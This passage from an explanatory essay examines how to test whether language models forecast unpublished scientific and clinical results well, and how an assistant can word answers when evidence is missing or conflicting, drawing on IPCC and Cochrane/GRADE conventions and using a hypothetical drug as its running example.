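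The drawback is that the wait can last months or years, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A quicker version is to ask a model about results published after its training data ended. These results already exist, but the model should not have learned them.

Live tests of this kind are already common for current affairs. One, ForecastBench, asks for the probabilities of events that are still undecided, as Epoch AI describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. News events usually have plenty of recent text about them, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do on questions that nobody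 has studied.

### When results leak into the training data

The quicker test fails if the training corpus contains the results, and even a partial trace can distort the scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leaked information, and the event happens, so the outcome is 1. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If half the information leaks (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 70% and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

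Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff is a common but unreliable way to detect leakage, as Zhang and Stadie show. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. The models could not have memorised these answers, but their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. One remedy is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because without leakage, error should rise gradually.

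Telling a model to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This closed only about half of the gap between the models' scores on events they had probably read about and their scores on events after their training. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed that the instruction had partly failed.

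Web searches limited to older pages can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that such leaks were widespread across about 390 questions.

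It is hard to establish when a clinical trial's results became public. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from trials with no public results before a set date. People rechecked 50 of the trials by hand and found one possible exception, a blurry LinkedIn photograph of a conference poster. Among three leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on four of six measures for trials whose results might have been in its training data, but last on four of six for a later set it could not have seen. Leakage could explain the difference, but by Zhang and Stadie's argument, so could fresher knowledge.

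A stated cutoff can also be wrong for a particular topic. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the open training corpus of the model OLMo-2 for documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The documents stopped on 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff on the model's information sheet.

### BrainBench

The best-known early test of this kind is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). It pairs abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with altered versions that report substantially different results. Models and neuroscientists had to pick the real abstract in each pair. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one it predicted better.

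The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%; guessing would give 50%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item were counted. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have been using the background and methods too. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that even models trained on reversed text did well, and attributed this to general pattern learning.

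Luo and colleagues used the difference in perplexity between the two versions as a measure of confidence. The larger it was, the more often the models were right, so they call the models calibrated. But the result shows only that confidence ranked the answers correctly, because a difference in perplexity is not a percentage and can't be compared directly with the share of right answers. The models also only had to recognise the real result, since it was always one of the two options.

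### Predicting experiments and trials

Predicting results is much harder when there are fewer clues. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions, most without answer options, about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how far each outcome could be predicted without running the experiment. A doctor needs to know something similar about velarin. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings predicted the models' successes better than the models' own ratings did. Sehwag and colleagues say the experiments came after the models' training data, but Wang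 and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff as August 2025, so its training data may include some of the papers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Two studies from November 2026 asked models for ranges instead of ratings. A model's 80% ranges for effect sizes should contain the published result 80% of the time. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans of economics studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model answered only about papers released after its cutoff. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) ran a similar test on 878 comparisons between a treatment and a control group in registered drug trials.

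| Study | Models | Stated confidence in the range | Results inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 75% to 83% |
| Vivalt | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65% |
| Koyun | Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 70% |
| Koyun | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 58% to 63% |

Vivalt's results are the best evidence so far that models can be well calibrated about studies whose results they have not seen. The models' ranges also tended to be wider where their errors were larger, so the widths gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict. Leakage seems unlikely to explain this. Vivalt removed papers with earlier public results, and the forecasts still beat a simple average of other papers' effects after she dropped up to half of the papers, starting with the most accurately forecast. Her prompt told models to allow for chance variation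 in the results, which may have helped their calibration.

The drug-trial models were clearly overconfident, even though many of the results were public before the Claude models' training ended. Koyun also tested how much they relied on the drug itself, by hiding its name and description and comparing the average squared errors:

skill from knowing the drug = 1 − (error with the drug shown / error with it hidden)

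For Claude Sonnet 5 this came to 0.20, so showing the model the drug removed a fifth of the error that remained when the drug was hidden. The model's error was 46% lower than that of predicting the average effect for every trial when the drug was hidden, and 57% lower when it was shown. Most of its success therefore came from the disease, the outcome measured and the rest of the trial's design. This somewhat understates the drug's role, because a model can often infer the type of drug from the design. The model's ranges were about as reliable with the drug hidden (69%) as with it shown (70%).

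A model could forecast a trial of velarin fairly well while using little information about the drug. Koyun could not tell whether memorised results contributed. For the 217 comparisons Llama could not have seen, knowing the drug added 0.01 to its skill, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

### Hiding the direct evidence

Researchers can also simulate missing evidence by withholding a completed experiment from the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) does this with three large biology datasets. A hypothesis might be that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results on related drugs, genes and cells, but not the experiment that tested the hypothesis, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

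Half of the hypotheses were true, so giving each one a 50% probability would result in a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that, although they gave the true hypothesis a higher probability in about 75% of random pairs of one true and one false hypothesis. Both models were underconfident, since the hypotheses were true more often than the models' probabilities implied.

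Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on such questions lowered its score to 0.177 in the best version. When the researchers trained that version on two datasets and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. On the drug data, all the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way, the kind of indirect evidence a model would need for velarin. The datasets are public, so models may have seen some of the withheld results.

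### Questions that never get a result

With all these tests, researchers can score only the questions that someone eventually studied. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 untested drugs a 5% chance of raising blood pressure in pregnancy. Companies then run trials of the 100 that look safest and find that five of them do raise it. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but the rate among the other 900, which no one tests, could be 15%.

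The newer studies have this problem too. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast. Koyun notes that sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials due to report. A fair check would require researchers to pick unstudied questions at random and answer them. That is feasible for experiments on cells, but much less so for studies of drugs in pregnancy.

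### Conflict zones with thin and thick press coverage

If models' confidence reflected the gaps in their training corpora, models would be less confident about places the press rarely covers. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared forecasts for 22 countries and measured coverage as the number of English-language news articles per conflict event. Coverage ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a roughly 220-fold difference.

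Two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, received only a country's name and a 30-day period. They had to answer whether deaths from conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The test had 660 cases, 30 for each country. The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall:

| Coverage | Cases | Actual escalations | Llama answered "yes" | GPT-4o answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
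| Thin (7 countries) | 210 | 53 | 210 | 145 |
| Medium (11 countries) | 330 | 74 | 211 | 128 |
| Heavy (4 countries) | 120 | 5 | 35 | 0 |

Llama predicted an escalation in every thinly covered case and was right in a quarter of them. In the heavily covered countries, GPT-4o always answered "no" and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

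That seems right for Llama, but GPT-4o's answers are harder to interpret. "No" was correct in 115 of the 120 heavily covered cases, so a model that gave each case a 4% chance of escalation would be almost perfectly calibrated and would still answer "no" every time. The five cases that did escalate are also too few to judge a model by.

It is also unclear whether press coverage caused the pattern. Llama also answered "yes" in all 30 cases for Israel, which had the most articles per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most articles in total. It never answered "yes" for Poland or Belarus, which had almost no conflict. Its answers therefore follow a country's reputation for violence at least as closely as they follow press coverage. Ukraine's coverage counts as only medium because the measure divides articles by events, so the measure may be a poor guide to how much text about a country the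 corpus contains.

Adding the number of conflict events in the previous three months made the forecasts worse overall. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.33 to 0.17, and Llama's from 0.37 to 0.25. But the counts helped in the heavily covered countries, where GPT-4o predicted three of the five escalations. A simple statistical model scored 0.40 and predicted all five. It wasn't given the country's name, but its data on recent deaths and events was more detailed than the language models' data.

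The study can't show whether models are less confident where their corpus has gaps, because the models answered only "yes" or "no". It also did not separate periods before and after their training cutoffs. Asking the models for percentage forecasts about future periods would solve both problems. In the thinly covered countries, a constant forecast of 25% would get a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), while answering "yes" with certainty would get 0.75.

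### Questions that reasoning can settle

Some questions can be answered without a new study, even though no text answers them. A corpus that lacks the solution to an open mathematics problem may still contain the definitions and theorems from which it follows. In October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

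Confidence is also easier to check in mathematics, because people or a computer can verify a proof as soon as it exists. Khaitan and colleagues could therefore score a model's confidence on open conjectures without waiting for an experiment. However, a failed attempt to prove a conjecture does not show that it is false, because the model may have missed a proof.

The velarin question is different because everything in the corpus is compatible both with the drug raising blood pressure in pregnancy and with its having no effect. Better reasoning about related drugs may improve the estimate, but it cannot replace the missing trial. A model can help plan that trial by calculating how many women it would need, which requires no data on velarin. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 7% in the share of women with high blood pressure, at the usual significance threshold, the trial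 would need about 2,200 women in each group.

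## What should a model say when it has no evidence?

A doctor whose patient is already pregnant can't wait for a trial of 4,400 women, so when the doctor asks a model for help, it has to answer from whatever evidence exists. Scientists who report evidence to governments and patients have long had the same problem, and some of their organisations have written rules for handling it.

### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

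The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its reports have hundreds of authors, who need to use the same words for the same degree of certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks them to rate findings on two scales. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. Authors use the two ratings to choose a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high", which is a judgment about the finding and not a probability.

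The guidance has separate terms for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. Authors should give the likelihood of an outcome only if their confidence is high or very high. The guidance also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. In the earlier example, velarin stopped migraine attacks in 50 of 100 patients, so an author who trusted those data could say it was "about as likely as not" to work for the next patient. If nobody had taken velarin, the author would have to describe the evidence instead.

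The two scales largely separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence. If ten trials find harm and ten do not, there is a lot of evidence but low agreement. But the evidence rating also depends partly on consistency, so a conflict can lower both ratings. The lowest evidence rating is "limited", so the scales also have no term for no evidence at all. If every expert extrapolated from the same related drug, an author might write "limited evidence, high agreement" about a question that nobody had studied.

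Mastrandrea and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring authors to include a "traceable account" in the text, which describes the evidence and how they judged it. When an effect could go in either direction, authors should explain the evidence for each direction.

### Certainty in medical reviews

Cochrane and many other medical organisations use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

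- The studies have flaws that could bias them.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- The evidence is indirect, for example because it comes from different patients.
- The estimate is imprecise, usually because there were few patients.
- Unpublished studies have probably distorted the picture.

Conflicting trials, one tiny trial and a set of trials in men could therefore all get the same rating. Reviewers record their reasons in notes, but the rating does not show them. GRADE's developers once tried to put the reason into the wording. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early version used "we are very uncertain" for evidence that was only imprecise and "possibly" for evidence that was both imprecise and at risk of bias. The developers dropped the distinction because the rating reflects how uncertain the reviewers are, whatever the cause.

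Cochrane's system for rating certainty has no level for missing evidence. *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) defines "very low" as meaning that the true effect is probably very different from the estimate, and without a study there is no estimate. Reviewers may also have no estimate when the evidence is good. For example, one table in Cochrane's handbook covers compression stockings on long flights. None of the 2,821 passengers in nine studies developed a blood clot with symptoms, so the table lists the effect as "not estimable". But zero cases in that many people suggests that the risk is below about 1 in 900, and according to a note to the table, reviewers may rate the certainty as high in such cases. A model that learned only the words "not estimable" could easily treat this result as missing evidence.

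The table below applies both systems to the question of whether velarin causes high blood pressure in pregnancy. The ratings are rough, since they would also depend on how well the researchers ran the trials.

| Evidence | IPCC terms | GRADE certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty trials agree on harm | Robust evidence, high agreement | High | Velarin increases it |
| Ten find harm, ten do not | Medium or robust evidence, low agreement | Moderate or low | Velarin probably increases it, or may do so |
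| One trial of 40 women | Limited evidence | Low or very low | Velarin may increase it, but the evidence is very uncertain |
| Large trials find no effect | Robust evidence, high agreement | High | Velarin makes little or no difference |
| No trial | Nothing below "limited" | None | We found no studies |

### How reviewers word a gap

The standard wordings come from workshops and a survey in which Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people who write or use reviews to rate sample sentences. In one example, 37% of respondents found "may reduce the outcome slightly but we are uncertain" unacceptable, and in another 46% did. Some suggested writing that the evidence is uncertain instead. Several found "may" vague because it can also mean "may not". Half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural.

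Santesso and colleagues also list phrases that confuse readers, including "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support". The Cochrane handbook had already warned reviewers about "no evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect", because authors often misuse them.

In 2023, a Cochrane review of ways to slow respiratory viruses caused a public dispute about masks. It pooled six trials of wearing masks in the community and found that the risk of a confirmed infection was 1.01 times as high with masks as without, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. The trials were therefore compatible with masks preventing more than a quarter of infections, having no effect, or doing some harm. The review concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. Its lead author told a news outlet that there was "just no evidence" that they make any difference, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief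 had to issue a clarification. The review's wording followed GRADE's method, in which reviewers describe the size of an effect from the best estimate alone. Only the word "probably" then conveys the uncertainty, and readers can easily overlook it.

Cochrane has separate guidance for summaries aimed at the public, based partly on feedback from more than 450 volunteers. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, tell authors not to write "very low-certainty evidence", because readers find such terms hard to understand. For that level they suggest "We do not know if" the treatment has an effect. When there is nothing to report, the suggested sentence is "We found no studies to help us answer our question." (The guidance gives this as the example for studies without usable results, and gives a sentence about a study without usable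 results as the example for no studies, so it seems to have swapped the two.)

A patient who reads only "we do not know" can't tell which situation applies. The rest of the template helps. If the review could not answer its question, the first key message should state that and give the reason, for instance that the reviewers found no studies, and the last should state what future studies should do. The summary should also report whether the studies looked for unwanted effects, and end with the month and year of the search. Even simple words can be hard to translate. Pitcher and colleagues note that "probably" has no single equivalent in Chinese and that French has at least three ways to translate "may".

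### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish much less detailed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence.

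Neither of these norms distinguishes an untested drug from one with conflicting trials. A model could follow both norms by answering "50%" for each drug, since calibration doesn't depend on how much evidence supports a probability.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Express uncertainty" as a default behavior. The first version of the Spec ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. That ranking is useful only where somebody can tell which answers are right. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat unsupported premises. The clarification could matter for velarin, because people often ask why a drug has some effect when nobody has shown that it does.

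The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec may change little in practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and effect (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new version.

### How readers understand the signal

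In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction. These effects were not statistically significant, but as with Altman and Bland's trials, that doesn't show that the phrases do nothing.

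This result need not conflict with the GRADE survey, whose respondents preferred to attribute uncertainty to the evidence and not to the reviewers. The two phrasings describe different things, and an answer about velarin can use both. The first person is accurate in "I found no trial" because the search may have failed, while "The trials disagree" describes the trials themselves and would be true whoever reported it.

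Without such signals, people tend to trust a model's answers too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. Readers' estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. This is worrying for untested drugs, because a model can easily write a long, fluent explanation from indirect evidence.

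Readers who aren't told how good the evidence is tend to assume it is good. In two experiments published in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans an infographic on how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. Some versions described the evidence as high quality, some as low quality, and some didn't mention its quality. People who got no information about quality responded much like those told it was high. Those told it was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. At least for this kind of message, then, failing to mention that evidence is weak leads people to trust the information more than they would if they were told.

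Vague words don't solve the problem either. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, as they did when it referred to deafness rather than insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. "Velarin could possibly harm the baby" might therefore frighten a patient more than the evidence justifies. Speakers often use round numbers such as 50% when they don't know the true value, even though a number looks more exact than a word.

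Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust in the long run. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose more credibility when wrong than speakers who hedged. Most of these studies were of human speakers, so the effect may differ for machines.

More recent work supports giving readers something they can check. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

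Readers may also react differently to disagreement among experts than to other kinds of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice treated disagreement and gaps in knowledge as separate categories. Messages about disagreement tended to have negative effects, such as lower trust, while numerical ranges and probabilities generally had neutral or positive ones. A model that described a gap as a controversy could needlessly reduce trust in the underlying science.

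### The parts of a useful signal

Linguists distinguish a speaker's commitment to a claim from the evidence for it, which can be direct or indirect. A single word such as "may" can't convey both. Some languages mark the kind of evidence in their grammar, but English speakers usually have to add it in a separate phrase. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight older open models could choose the right degree of commitment. In one of their stories, a toy is hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third; if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose correctly in 80% to 95% of cases, and the smaller ones in 51% to 72%. All of the model families did better when the evidence settled the answer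 ("must") than when it left the answer open ("may").

The practices of the IPCC and Cochrane, together with the reader studies, suggest a signal with five parts:

- What the model looked for, where and when. A reader can then judge whether a trial would have turned up, and repeat the search.
- How much direct evidence there is, in studies and people. "One trial of 40 women" is harder to misread than "limited evidence".
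- Whether the direct evidence agrees, and if not, what might explain the difference.
- What indirect evidence suggests, and why it might not apply.
- What would settle the question. This could be a new trial, a closer look at existing ones, or a decision about how much risk to accept.

The answer itself should come first, because a person may read only the opening lines. Each part can be very short, and some are unnecessary when the evidence is good. For example, a reader does not need to know about studies in rats if twenty trials agree.

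Suppose a model has searched PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, and its system prints the database names and the date below every answer. It could then answer the question about velarin and high blood pressure in pregnancy as follows.

- If twenty trials agree: "Yes, velarin raises the risk. Twenty trials compared it with placebo in pregnant women, and in all of them high blood pressure was more common with velarin. The open question is whether the benefit for your patient is worth that risk."
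- If ten trials find harm and ten do not: "It probably does in some circumstances. Ten trials found more high blood pressure with velarin and ten did not. Chance alone would rarely produce ten such findings, so the effect may depend on the dose or the stage of pregnancy. Comparing the existing trials on those points might settle it without a new one."
- If there is one small trial: "It's too early to tell. In the only trial, 3 of 20 women on velarin developed high blood pressure, compared with 1 of 20 on placebo. That fits anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 women in each group."
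- If large trials find no effect: "Velarin makes little or no difference to blood pressure in pregnancy. Among 12,000 women the rate was 5% with or without it, and the margin of error was under one percentage point. This doesn't rule out other harms, such as effects on the baby."
- If there is no trial: "This appears to be untested. I looked for studies of pregnant women who took velarin and found none. That is not a sign of safety, because trials usually leave pregnant women out. A related drug raised blood pressure in pregnant rats, which is a reason for caution but may not apply to people. Following women who have already taken velarin would be a quick first step. Until then, a drug with a record in pregnancy would be easier to justify."

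"I don't know" would fairly summarize three of these answers, but each leads to a different next step. If the registry listed a completed trial without results, the model should change the last answer to report that the trial exists, since the company may already have the answer.

### Objections

There is good reason for a model not to reply with "no evidence" alone. People still have to decide what to do, so an answer that dwells on the lack of evidence may seem useless to them, and it could even do harm. Some women might stop a medicine on reading that it is untested in pregnancy, and for a condition such as severe asthma, stopping can be more dangerous than the drug. An answer that also gives the best available estimate and the risk of doing nothing is not open to these objections. Cochrane forbids its summaries to recommend treatments, but an assistant that knows the patient's situation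 can reasonably go a little further, as the last answer above does.

Others object that indirect evidence is often so strong that the lack of a trial doesn't matter. The standard example is the parachute. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes and, as a joke with a serious point, reported that there were none. Robert Yeh and colleagues ran one in 2018. They randomly gave 23 people a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from an aircraft parked on the ground. They found no difference in deaths or major injuries.

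The signal should prevent a model from reporting this trial as direct evidence of no effect, since jumping from a parked aircraft is only indirect evidence about jumping from a flying one. Physics and experience leave no serious doubt that parachutes work in real jumps. The IPCC guidance allows authors to state such findings as plain facts, and a model should do the same. But few medical treatments are like parachutes. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues examined 35 practices that medical authors had compared to parachutes. They found randomised trials for 22 of the practices, and only six had shown a clear benefit. The earlier example of folic acid and pre-eclampsia is a similar warning.

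A more practical worry is that people ignore warnings they see all the time. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors override between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. A general disclaimer under every answer would probably fare no better, and it would also contain very little information. Suppose that one in ten drug questions concerns something nobody has studied:

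| | Warning appears when the drug is untested | Warning appears when it has been tested | Chance that a drug with a warning is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Specific signal | 80% | 5% | 64% |

The disclaimer barely changes the starting figure of 10%. The specific signal misses more of the untested drugs, but a doctor who sees it has a reason to stop. This is a reason to make the signal rare and concrete, but the figures are invented, and no model has yet shown this accuracy on questions nobody has studied. The IPCC faces the same trade-off and tells authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. That keeps reports readable, but readers can't tell which other gaps the authors left out. In a conversation, the user has already chosen the question, so the model has less reason to leave out the gap.

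The most serious objection is that a model can't verify its own claims about its training corpus. It has no list of what the corpus contains, and its sense of familiarity is unreliable. When a model listed open mathematical problems, for instance, it included five that people had already solved. A sentence such as "my training data contains no trial of velarin" would sound authoritative but have no better basis than the answer it is meant to qualify.

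A model should therefore not make claims about its corpus. It can report a search, which other people can repeat. The software can print the databases, search terms and date directly from its records, so that the model cannot misremember them. Without a search tool, the model can only report what it recalls. "I don't recall any trial of velarin in pregnancy, but I haven't searched, and I could have missed one" is weaker than the last of the five answers, but the doctor still learns from it what to check, and a librarian or a search engine could check it in a few minutes.
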